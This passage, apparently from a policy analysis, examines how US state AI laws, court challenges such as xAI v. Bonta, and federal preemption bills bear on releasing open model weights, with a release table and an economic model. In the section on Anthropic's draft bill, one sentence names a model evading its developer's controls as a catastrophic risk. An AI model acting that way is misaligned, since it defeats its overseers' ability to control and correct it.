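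*Briskin* supports California's jurisdiction over developers of hosted models more than over those that publish weights. Shopify allegedly put software on a device it knew was in California, whereas a developer that posts weights publicly may collect no user data and never learn where its users are. But if a developer gates the download and records each user's location, as Meta's form for SAM 3 does, and still supplies the file to Californians, it has knowingly dealt with people in the state. Gating therefore helps a developer avoid California's jurisdiction if it turns Californians away, but may expose the developer to it otherwise.

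A Chinese developer that publishes weights for the whole world could also argue that California's courts have no power over it because it never targeted the state. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a British company had sold machines through an American distributor, and the Supreme Court ruled that New Jersey's courts had no power over the company even though one of the machines had injured a worker there. No majority agreed on the reason. Federal rules sometimes let a court count a foreign company's contacts with the whole United States, but only for claims under federal law. The argument would be much weaker if the developer also sold Californians hosted access to the same model.

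Even if California won a case against a Chinese developer with no American assets, it would have trouble collecting, since a Chinese court is unlikely to enforce a penalty owed to an American state. California could collect much more easily from an American developer, so most of the legal risk falls on American developers even though Californians can download Chinese models just as easily.

### What remains of the limit on regulating other states' commerce

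The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts infer that states may not burden that commerce too heavily even where Congress has not acted, a limit known as the dormant Commerce Clause. It mainly bars states from favouring their own businesses, which few AI laws openly do. Opponents of these laws rely instead on a rule against regulating conduct in other states and on the Pike balancing test.

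Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a state law that treats local and outside businesses alike survives unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In that case, Arizona had ordered a company to pack its Arizona-grown cantaloupes inside the state so that the boxes would advertise their origin. The company already packed them nearby in California, and a new plant in Arizona would have cost about $200,000. The Supreme Court struck down the order because promoting the reputation of Arizona's fruit did not justify that burden.

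*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made both arguments harder to make. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cruelly small spaces, and most of the affected farms were in other states. The producers argued that a state law is almost always invalid if in practice it controls business elsewhere. All nine justices rejected that rule because many ordinary state laws have that effect.

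The justices disagreed about *Pike*. Four of them, not a majority as Perault and Ramaswamy write, found the burden on the pork producers insufficient. The other five thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, but one of them, Amy Coney Barrett, voted against the producers because she thought judges could not weigh economic costs against moral benefits. Six justices wanted to keep the balancing test, so a developer can still use it, but the developer would have to show more than high compliance costs. The law survived even though the dissenters cited a 9.2% rise in the producers' costs.

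A few courts still strike down laws for directly regulating other states' commerce. In 2025 the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota blocked a state law on drug prices because the law controlled sales between manufacturers and wholesalers outside Minnesota whenever the drug later reached a Minnesotan. This is the most useful precedent for a developer who uploads weights in Ohio and then owes duties in New York because someone else used them there. But New York's law requires disclosure and does not set the terms of the original transaction, and the appeals court's rulings do not bind judges in New York or California.

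### Andreessen Horowitz's argument and a reply

Perault and Ramaswamy argue that many state AI laws fail under the dormant Commerce Clause. Their employer, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in the kind of startup they want courts to protect, which they call "Little Tech". Their best argument is that developers of open weights have fewer choices than the pork producers had. A pork producer could make all its pork to California's standard, keep a separate supply for the state, or stop selling there. A developer of open weights has only the first option, which is to make the whole release meet the state's standard.

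They add that developers often cannot pass their costs on to customers because the models are free. They anticipate the objection that giving a product away is only a preferred way of doing business, which *Ross* does not protect. They reply that accepting this objection would let New York end free access to AI models nationwide, and that two successive presidential administrations have supported open models. Presidential support shows that open models may have national value, but it does not establish a constitutional right to distribute them without state-imposed duties.

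*State Regulation of Online Behavior* (2023), by the law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh, answers this kind of argument. It argues that online services can now cheaply determine which state a user is in and apply that state's rules only there, so one state's law need not control what happens in the others. This reply is strong for laws about hosted models but much weaker for laws about open weights.

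For open weights, there is a better reply in *Ross*. If a developer cannot leave a state, the burden is harder to avoid, but it is not necessarily large. California's frontier law mostly requires paperwork from companies that can afford to train a frontier model. Relative to the cost of training, that burden is probably much smaller than the one the pork producers alleged. New York's amended act is similar.

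Perault and Ramaswamy's account of the benefits is also weak. They claim that New York's RAISE Act had no provision to strengthen protection against unsafe AI, but they quote its requirement that developers "implement appropriate safeguards". Their most serious warning was that a New York plaintiff could stop a developer in Washington State from releasing an open model. New York has since dropped the ban that this warning was based on.

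A challenge to California's AI Transparency Act would be closer, because the act also covers hobbyists. A student in Ohio who shares a modified image model could argue that the act burdens people everywhere who do the same. California could answer that its residents benefit from knowing which pictures are fake, and that the act requires only what is technically feasible. The state would probably win against a company that could easily have added a mark, but its case against the student is less certain. The student, however, could not afford to litigate.

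A developer in China could make the same arguments and add that the state was interfering with foreign commerce. Courts give more weight to the need for one national policy in foreign commerce cases. The added argument would help mainly if the federal government had adopted a policy on foreign open models that conflicted with California's.

### Whether disclosure rules violate free speech

The First Amendment limits a state's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. This matters for open weights because most state AI laws now require disclosure. The leading case is about AB 2013, a California law in force since 1 January 2026. The law requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data used to train any generative system they make publicly available to Californians. It covers free models and substantial modifications made by fine-tuning, so many open releases need a summary.

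Elon Musk's xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025 over the state's AI transparency law. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* says the company claims that the law compels speech, takes property by exposing trade secrets, and is unconstitutionally vague. In March 2026 a federal district judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He decided only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, though AI Law Wiki calls this the first federal ruling to uphold a state AI transparency law.

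The trade-secret claim failed at this stage because xAI had described its supposed secrets too generally, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. On the speech claim, xAI wanted strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling state interest and a narrowly drawn law. States seldom pass that test. The judge instead treated the summaries as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial interest and a reasonable fit between that interest and the law.

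xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit and filed its opening brief on 15 May, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief on California's side on 22 July. As the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) explains, the brief asks for a standard even easier for the state to meet when a law requires accurate information about a commercial product. The institute argues that AB 2013 meets this standard because it informs users and does not appear to burden xAI's speech unduly. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed another supporting brief, joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups. Briefing was still under way in August 2026, and the court does not appear to have ruled since.

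Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that experts fear a broad ruling could invalidate existing and future transparency laws, not just the one on training data. Lawfare also expects the court's choice of standard to influence other cases. In 2024 the same appeals court sided with X, another of Musk's companies, against a California law that made social networks report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. Those disclosures required contested judgements, whereas a list of datasets is closer to plain fact.

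The release reports required by the frontier laws contain both facts, such as a model's release date, and judgements, such as a summary of its catastrophic risks. xAI could therefore lose its challenge to AB 2013 and another company could still win against part of SB 53. If xAI wins broadly, a developer publishing weights might no longer have to describe its data or its risk assessments, but it could still face claims for negligence or under the biometric laws.

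A ban on publishing weights would raise the separate question of whether weights are speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are a harder case because no person writes them and hardly anyone can read them. No court appears to have settled the question, which matters less while state laws regulate the documents that accompany a release rather than the release itself.

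xAI also sued over Colorado's AI Act on 9 April 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *xAI Takes AI Transparency Fight to 9th Circuit* (2026). That 2024 law deals with discrimination in consequential decisions, such as hiring, so it matters most to companies that build or use systems for such decisions. Colorado had already delayed it once. A ruling on duties for developers could still help someone who publishes a general model that another company later uses for hiring.

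### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can override state law (preemption) without meeting the Pike test, but a president cannot do so alone. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, partly on Commerce Clause grounds. The order also threatened some states' broadband funding and asked officials to draft legislation. It left every state AI law in force, so by itself it changed nothing for a developer deciding whether to release model weights.

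In March 2026 the White House released a framework asking Congress to preempt state rules. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reported that lawmakers in states with AI laws objected. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reported that AI executives met Trump in Washington in September and endorsed self-regulation while Newsom was deciding on another set of California bills.

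Several proposals have circulated in Congress, and none had become law by early December 2026:

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Likely effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Laws on AI development, for three years | Fewer state duties on developers, with federal audits for the largest |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Rules on transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk | One federal release report instead of several state ones, and federal power to stop a release |
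| Senate draft, September | State AI laws | A duty of care and federal power to block a model |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Some state AI laws | Federal power to block a model only if the risk is imminent |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the June draft. Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the draft would let states keep regulating how people use AI but not how companies build it, and lists AB 2013 among the laws it would displace. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the three frontier laws could also be displaced. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thinks its preemption is so broad that the draft would do more harm than good as written.

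Obernolte and Trahan then introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on 23 July. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) confirms that its preemption clause targets the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The clause covers only rules about catastrophic risk and preserves generally applicable laws. Illinois's biometric law and California's rules on marking AI images would therefore survive, and AB 2013 probably would too. Hobbyists who share image models would gain nothing, because the state laws that bind them would remain.

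The federal bill would change more for larger developers. Its heavier duties start at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending on AI development, both measured over three years. A company with $800 million in annual revenue that had spent $600 million on AI development in that period would not be subject to those duties, though California now requires it to publish a safety framework if it trains a frontier model. The bill would still require a transparency report from the company.

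The bill also lists "releasing a model weight" among the changes that can count as a substantial modification if they require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that had hosted a model for a year and then decided to publish its weights could therefore need a second report. The state laws give no such example.

Under the bill's emergency power, the Secretary of Commerce could stop an open release by suspending deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days. The order would extend to fine-tuned and compressed versions, and violations could cost up to $10 million each per day. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted together with them. It would not bind an unaffiliated person who had already downloaded the weights and was working alone. Officials would therefore have a reason to act before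 publication, when an order would be much more effective.

The bill had gone to two House committees by September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers preparing for it cannot count on Congress to displace it.

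The Senate proposal could matter more for open weights. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would create a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A duty of care could revive the dispute over SB 1047 at the national level. The effect would depend on whether the final text protected developers from liability for other people's conduct.

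*Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, asked Congress in June not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law. In October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been sharing with congressional offices. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that the state frontier laws call catastrophic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

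The imminence requirement works poorly for open weights because a published model might become dangerous only months later, when someone fine-tunes it or combines it with new tools, and by then a block would come too late. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably makes it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Anthropic also conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

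### Whether uncertainty discourages release

Release is less attractive when a developer is unsure whether a costly law applies than when there is no law, but more attractive than when the developer knows the law applies. Since publication is irreversible, uncertainty also gives developers a reason to wait.

In a hypothetical example, publishing a model now is worth 6 to its developer, but there is a 30% chance that a state law applies and will cost the developer 15. Publishing now therefore has an expected value of 6 − (0.3 × 15) = 1.5. If the developer waits a year for a court to decide, the model will be worth only 3, because better ones will have appeared. The developer will publish only if the court finds that the law does not apply, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 and is the better choice. If the model's value would drop to 2, waiting is worth only 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, and the developer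 should publish now. If the developer had known from the start that the law applied, it would not have published at all.

Open models lose their value quickly as new ones replace them, which favours publishing early. But the example treats a loss of 15 as equally serious for every developer, and a volunteer who could lose a house will be more cautious than a company with a legal department. It also assumes that the developer cannot reduce the loss by complying. Where compliance takes little extra work, as with a release report that California already requires, doubt about whether New York's version will survive should hardly affect the decision.

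Meta blamed unpredictable regulation when it withheld its multimodal models from the EU, so uncertainty can matter to a large developer too. Federal preemption would reduce that uncertainty only if Congress defined precisely which state laws it displaced. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers. Its sponsors clearly mean this to cover the existing frontier laws, but a state could argue that duties already in force are not new, and developers would have to wait for another court ruling.

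## What release decisions show

Congress has not overridden any state AI law, so California's SB 53 was in force in 2026, and the New York and Illinois frontier laws were due to take effect in January 2027. If SB 53 discouraged open releases, the developers it covers should have released fewer or weaker open models than before. Meta and Google, which it probably covers, both released new open models that year. No developer appears to have publicly cited a state law as a reason for keeping a model's weights private.

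### Open and closed releases since 2025

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open language models in more than six years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called them "complementary to our other products", according to VentureBeat. That January, after the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, chief executive Sam Altman had admitted that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about opening its models (Fortune, 2025).

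Meta changed course twice in 2026. In April it launched Muse Spark as a proprietary model, which Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called a clean break from the open Llama family. On 10 August it published the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to release those of Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched as a closed model five days earlier. In October it published Muse Spark Open, apparently the promised model, but kept its newest system, Muse Wonder, private.

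Some developers outside the US tightened their terms. Codersera lists Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0, but Kanerika's *Open Source LLMs in 2026*, with licences checked on 2 November, lists Mistral Large 4 under custom terms. It also lists custom terms for GLM-5.3, although Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, published Kimi K3's weights in July but had not published Kimi K3.1 Pro's by November. Google, by contrast, replaced the custom terms of its earlier Gemma models with Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4.

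| Developer | Model | Weights and licence | Places excluded | Reason given, where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss (August 2025) | Open, Apache 2.0 | None | Complements its other products |
| Meta | Llama 4 (April 2025) | Open, custom | EU | Regulatory uncertainty, for the exclusion |
| Meta | Muse Spark (April 2026) | Closed | Not applicable | Security and performance, stated later as a general policy |
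| Meta | Muse Glimmer (August 2026) | Open, Apache 2.0 | None | Competition with foreign developers |
| Meta | Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | Open, custom | None announced | Wider access to AI |
| Google | Gemma 4 (April 2026) | Open, Apache 2.0 | None | |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 (by May 2026) | Open, reportedly permissive | None reported | |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 (January 2025) | Open, MIT | None | |
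| Microsoft | MAI models (April 2026) | Closed | Not applicable | |
| Mistral | Large 3 | Open, Apache 2.0 | None | |
| Mistral | Large 4 (October 2026) | Open, custom | None reported | Competition with Chinese developers, according to press reports |
| DeepSeek | V4 (2026) | Open, MIT | None | |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.7 Max (2026) | Closed | Not applicable | |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max (2026) | Open, custom | None reported | |
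| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 (2026) | Open, MIT | None | |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 (2026) | Open, custom | None reported | |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Open | None reported | |
| Tencent | Hy3 (July 2026) | Open, Apache 2.0 | None | Commitment to openness |

The Nemotron 3 entry relies on a weak source, Intelligibberish's *Open Source AI Wins* (2026), which describes a whole month of releases as permissively licensed.

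Chinese developers published most of the large models with permissive licences. Keenable's web scan, *Seventeen post-January releases clear the size, license and GPQA filters*, found 17 such models with more than 30 billion parameters released after January 2026, at least 12 of them from Chinese companies. Nvidia's only entry was a compressed version of GLM-5.2. The list is incomplete because it omits Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model that, according to Tunguz, the American company Thinking Machines released under Apache 2.0 in July.

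Meta may also have dropped its exclusion of the EU. Under its Llama 4 policy, Meta would have withheld Muse Spark Open from European developers because the model accepts images. The model's announcement does not mention an excluded territory, and Nebius, one of the companies hosting it, is Dutch.

### Whether SB 53 changed what developers published

SB 53 gave Meta little reason to withhold Muse Spark's weights, since any release report the law required would have been the same whether Meta hosted the model or let people download it. Meta's decision came about three months after the law took effect, which is consistent with the law discouraging openness, but Meta started publishing weights again four months later, with the law unchanged.

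SB 53 may not cover even the largest open models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for each token. By the rule of thumb used earlier, it would reach the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations only after training on about 400 trillion tokens. DeepSeek V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters, would need about 340 trillion. Reinforcement learning also counts towards the threshold and could add many operations, so either model could still be covered. But SB 53 probably affected few of the releases in the table directly.

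The law may have changed what Meta publishes alongside its weights. When Meta released Llama 4 in 2025, it published no assessment of the models against its own safety framework (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). The framework did not commit Meta to publishing one. With Muse Spark Open, Meta announced that the model had met the framework's thresholds for release, put detailed results in the model card and promised a full evaluation report.

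SB 53 requires these kinds of disclosure for covered models. The timing is consistent with the law having had an effect, but Meta has not named it as the reason. Meta had also rewritten its framework, and *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) reports that the company had announced an independent board structure for release decisions.

A comparison of releases before and after SB 53 came into force on 1 January 2026 can't rule out a small effect. Newsom signed the law in September 2025, so companies had time to prepare, and only a handful of developers train models large enough to fall under it. Outsiders also don't usually learn about models that a company considered publishing but kept private. The stricter licences from Mistral and Z.ai suggest that developers were becoming more protective of their best models for commercial reasons, since a California law is a less likely explanation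 for decisions made in France and China.

### Other explanations for the decisions

Revenue is the simplest explanation for keeping a leading model closed, since anyone can host an open one and compete with its developer for customers. *Life After Llama*, a commentary on Meta's April decision, makes this argument about Muse Spark. It cites a private preview of paid access for software developers as a sign that Meta wanted to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers.

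*The Open Secret* also cites cost as a reason Meta stopped publishing weights. When Meta spent about $30 billion a year on AI infrastructure, it could afford to give its models away and benefit from other people's improvements. Its planned capital spending for 2026 was $115 billion to $135 billion. Higher spending makes free release harder to justify, but it does not explain why Meta began publishing weights again in August.

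Competition better explains Meta's open-weight releases. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg published an essay alongside Muse Glimmer criticising American "restrictions" for benefiting "foreign labs". Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wants open AI development to remain centred in the United States. Patience gives a more commercial explanation, that open models let Meta reach people through hardware it does not control. Meta's optimisation of Muse Spark Open to run on two of Apple's desktop computers supports this explanation.

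Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta cites security and performance as its reasons for keeping its most advanced models closed. Security may be a real concern, but keeping the models closed also protects revenue, so outsiders cannot tell how much security mattered. In September, Meta had still not decided whether to publish Muse Spark 1.3, which Wang ranked ahead of every Chinese model.

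Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, connects that decision to the EU's AI Act, whose open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Losing the exemption would make publishing the weights less attractive than it is for a smaller model. Publishing would still require no more documentation than hosting a closed model, because closed models get no exemption either.

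Kitson suggests that Meta released Muse Spark Open partly to benefit from the exemption. This is doubtful because the model's licence limits commercial use. The exemption is more likely to have influenced the release of Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model under Apache 2.0.

Federal policy had the clearest effect on major releases in 2026, though the affected models were hosted. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 in June at the US government's request and released it on 9 July. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) calls it the first American frontier model cleared through a government access process. Anthropic had disabled its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for all users after a federal export-control order of 12 June, according to *OpenAI launching most advanced GPT model after delaying release* (2026). Anthropic could not have disabled the models for all users if it had published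 their weights.

The same article reports that Chinese authorities had discussed with technology companies whether to restrict overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Such restrictions could reduce open releases far more than any American state law, but there is no evidence that they explain Moonshot's decision on Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### The open-weight letter of July 2026

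On 24 July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published a letter urging policymakers to support open weights. More than 270 had signed by the time Microsoft closed the list. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI joined within days despite offering mostly closed models, but Anthropic did not. Axios suggests that a company's business model helps predict its position. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to anyone who runs a model, while Anthropic sells access to its own.

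Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) does not mention state law, though it warns against "premature restrictions on open models", a phrase broad enough to include state rules. The signatories argued that open models widen access, increase competition and give customers more control. They conceded that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They asked for more computing power for researchers and startups, shared training resources, and protection for distillation.

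The signatories knew about the state disputes. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator had fought SB 1047, and Mozilla, Hugging Face and Black Forest Labs had just asked California to change its licensing rule for AI-generated media. They could have named state law in the letter if it had been their main worry. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to prevent federal limits, and he considered that fear reasonable after what had happened to Fable 5. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 eight days before the letter, while officials in Washington were debating how to respond to Chinese open models.

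The letter's omission of states is only modest evidence, because the letter was a short appeal for a national policy, and companies often save their objections to a particular bill for the legislators who can amend it. Still, the letter does not support a claim that more than 270 organisations blamed state laws for a lack of open models.

### Comparing the cases

In the table below, "stated reason" means a developer publicly cited the law or its regulators as the reason for a decision. "Inference" means the timing or terms of the decision point to a rule the developer did not name. "Prediction" means somebody expected an effect that nobody has yet documented.

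| Rule | Main duty | Could the developer meet it after release? | Who was covered | What developers did | Did the law change? | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois and Texas biometric laws | Get consent before collecting face or voice data | Not for recordings already used in training | Companies of any size | Meta withdrew face filters and blocked a voice demo in both states | Texas exempted most AI training; Illinois reduced damages | Stated reason for the filters; inference for the demo |
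| California SB 1047 | Take reasonable care against catastrophic misuse | Partly, through testing before release | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Opposed the bill or sought amendments | Legislators narrowed it; Newsom vetoed it | Prediction |
| EU privacy and AI rules | Protect personal data; document models | Mostly | Developers that supply the EU market | Meta excluded EU developers | No change traced to the exclusion | Stated reason, but an imprecise one |
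| EU, UK and South Korean rules | Tencent named none | Unclear | Unclear | Tencent excluded all three, then dropped the exclusion for new models | No change traced to the exclusion | Inference |
| State frontier laws | Publish safety documents and report incidents | Mostly | Developers using over 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for large companies | Kept publishing weights | New York removed its ban on unreasonably risky releases | Inference that SB 53 changed disclosures; prediction for New York and Illinois |
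| California's original licensing rule for AI media | Revoke licences of users who remove marks | Not under an irrevocable licence | Providers with over a million monthly users | GitHub and others sought an amendment | Yes, developers may now send a notice instead | Prediction |
| California's hosting-platform rule | Do not knowingly offer unmarked systems | Yes for the platform's own page, not for copies elsewhere | Platforms of any size | No documented response; the rule starts in January 2027 | Not yet | Prediction |
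| California AB 1043 | Ask for users' ages and report them to apps | Yes in new versions, not in copies people don't update | Operating-system providers of any size | MidnightBSD excluded Californians, then built the tools | Yes, most open-source systems became exempt | Stated reason |

The best-documented withdrawals from US states involve hosted features and an operating system. There is no equally well-documented case of a developer keeping AI model weights private because of a state law. Meta's exclusion of the EU is closer, but it was only a licence term.

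Legislators also removed several duties that open-weight developers could not have met, and did so before those duties had much time to affect anyone. They cut the broad shutdown clause from SB 1047 before the final vote, and the bill never became law. California's rule on revoking licences applied for about eight weeks, and legislators added the open-source exemption to the age law before the law's duties began. The lack of cancelled releases is therefore partly due to successful objections, and does not show that the original rules would have been harmless.

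The record also overrepresents large companies because journalists notice when Meta withholds a model, whereas a student's decision not to upload one goes unannounced. California's rules on marking AI media have covered such a student only since 30 September 2026, and any effect on hobbyists may be visible only as a fall in uploads to sites such as Hugging Face.

### Which drafting choices matter

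A law's size threshold determines whether it applies to people who could not afford to comply. The frontier laws exclude nearly everyone who modifies an open model, but California's rules on AI media now cover them. Developers of open weights can apply a threshold based on computing more easily than one based on monthly users, though a computing threshold can become outdated. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* favors SB 53 over SB 1047 but says SB 53's value depends partly on whether the state keeps its definition of "frontier" current.

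Knowledge requirements, like the one in California's amended licensing rule, protect developers from liability for problems they cannot see, but also give them a reason to avoid looking for problems. A legislature could reduce that incentive by requiring developers to keep a public address for complaints and treating a specific, credible complaint as proof that the developer knew of the problem.

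Duties that a developer can complete before release suit open weights best, because the developer still has the only copy. SB 53 relies heavily on such duties and omits SB 1047's shutdown requirement, which critics had called technically infeasible and a barrier to open source, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A duty that applies after release can also work if it depends on what the developer learns, such as a duty to report an incident after discovering it.

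An exemption based on the licence, like the one in the age law, is easy to apply but doesn't take into account the developer's resources or the model's risks. Which models it covers also depends on the definition of open source. Under Singapore's governance framework, for example, an open-source model is expected to come with all the code, documentation and data needed to retrain it, which is more than the EU requires. The Software Freedom Conservancy claims that none of the companies lobbying California releases a complete generative system under an open-source licence. Under a definition that strict, an exemption would cover few of the models in the release table.

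Derek Slater proposes instead matching each duty to what an actor knows and controls, though he does not think openness should exempt anyone from regulation. He cites the EU's Cyber Resilience Act as an example of fitting duties to each actor's role. The Act largely excludes free software supplied outside commercial activity and sets lighter duties for some organisations that support such software.

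*Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) proposes a stricter approach. It would hold open and proprietary systems to the same standards, with a narrow safe harbour for genuine non-commercial research. The safe harbour would protect a university laboratory but not a startup, and probably not a hobbyist whose model had no research purpose.

Slater's test must specify when to measure control. A developer gives up most of its control by publishing the weights, so a law that measured control only afterwards would reward developers for giving it up. If the law measures control just before publication, the developer is responsible for the decision to release and the tests behind it, and other people become responsible for what they later do with their copies. This version is compatible with Özcan and colleagues' proposal to make openness depend on a risk assessment.

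Slater adds that developers secured the California amendments because people with technical and legal expertise took part in the legislative process, and that a small project may not have anyone who can do that in several states at once.

### An economic model of openness rules

Exemptions like the EU's encourage openness by freeing open models from duties that closed ones must meet. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) study this kind of rule as a game between a generalist, who develops a general-purpose model, and a specialist, who fine-tunes it for a particular use. Before they start, a regulator sets a threshold θ for how open a model must be to count as open source, and a penalty p for models below it. The penalty represents the cost of the duties from which open models are exempt.

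The players first bargain over δ, the generalist's share of revenue from a closed model. The generalist then chooses an openness level ω between 0 and 1, where 1 means that every component is public and anyone may use it freely. Finally, the specialist decides how far to improve the model, from its initial performance α₀ to a final level α₁. Revenue is equal to α₁, and the generalist's payoff is:

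[εω + δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p

The penalty p applies only if ω is below θ. The generalist gives up direct revenue as it opens the model but gains reputation, which ε measures. It spends more on preparing the release, α₀ω, and less on hosting, since c is the cost of running the model per unit of performance. The specialist finds an open model cheaper to improve but has to pay more to run it. Its best choice, if it takes part, is:

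α₁ = α₀ + ω[1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω]/2

To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, let α₀ = 1, δ = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and c = 0.05, and suppose the revenue share stays fixed.

| Threshold and penalty | Payoff if almost fully closed | Payoff if just open enough | Generalist's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.2, p = 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.20 | Stay closed and pay |
| θ = 0.2, p = 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.20 | Open the model |
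| θ = 0.5, p = 0.3 | 0.15 | −0.18 | Stay closed and pay |
| θ = 0.5, p = 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.18 | Release nothing |

A higher penalty leads the generalist to open the model if the threshold is low, but only costs the generalist money or drives it out of the market if the threshold is high. The study's main result is that the model's initial performance determines which change matters. A generalist with a strong model can earn plenty without a specialist's improvements, so it tends to keep the model closed. If the model is weaker, a moderate rule can leave both the generalist and the specialist better off, because the specialist's work increases the revenue they share.

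Qiu and colleagues find a similar pattern in actual releases, where stronger models tend to have more closed components. Meta's decision to publish Muse Spark Open and keep Muse Wonder private fits this pattern. DeepSeek's practice of publishing its flagship models fits less well, unless DeepSeek gains more reputation from openness than Meta does or expects to earn less from a closed model.

State laws mostly work differently, because none of the frontier laws rewards a developer for publishing weights. A duty that applied only to open releases would reduce the payoff from releasing weights. In the second row of the example, a cost of just over 0.05 would make the generalist stay closed. SB 53 applies to both hosted and open frontier models, so much of its cost would fall on both options and not affect the choice.

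The model leaves out competition between generalists, which seems to have influenced both OpenAI and Meta. It reduces openness to a single number and generally treats more openness and better performance as good, without counting safety risks. Its results depend on particular cost functions. Because it has only one regulator, it cannot show how a developer would weigh the duties one state imposes against the value of a release that reaches every state.

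## Whether discouraging open release makes AI safer

When a law leads a developer to keep a model's weights private, the effect on public safety depends largely on what people could do with that model that they couldn't already do with public ones. The most useful evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from laboratory biology and from hacking tests, which evaluators can run on simulated networks.

### Why withholding weights might help

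A developer that withholds a dangerous model's weights keeps the controls over misuse that publication would permanently end, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out. (AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute.)

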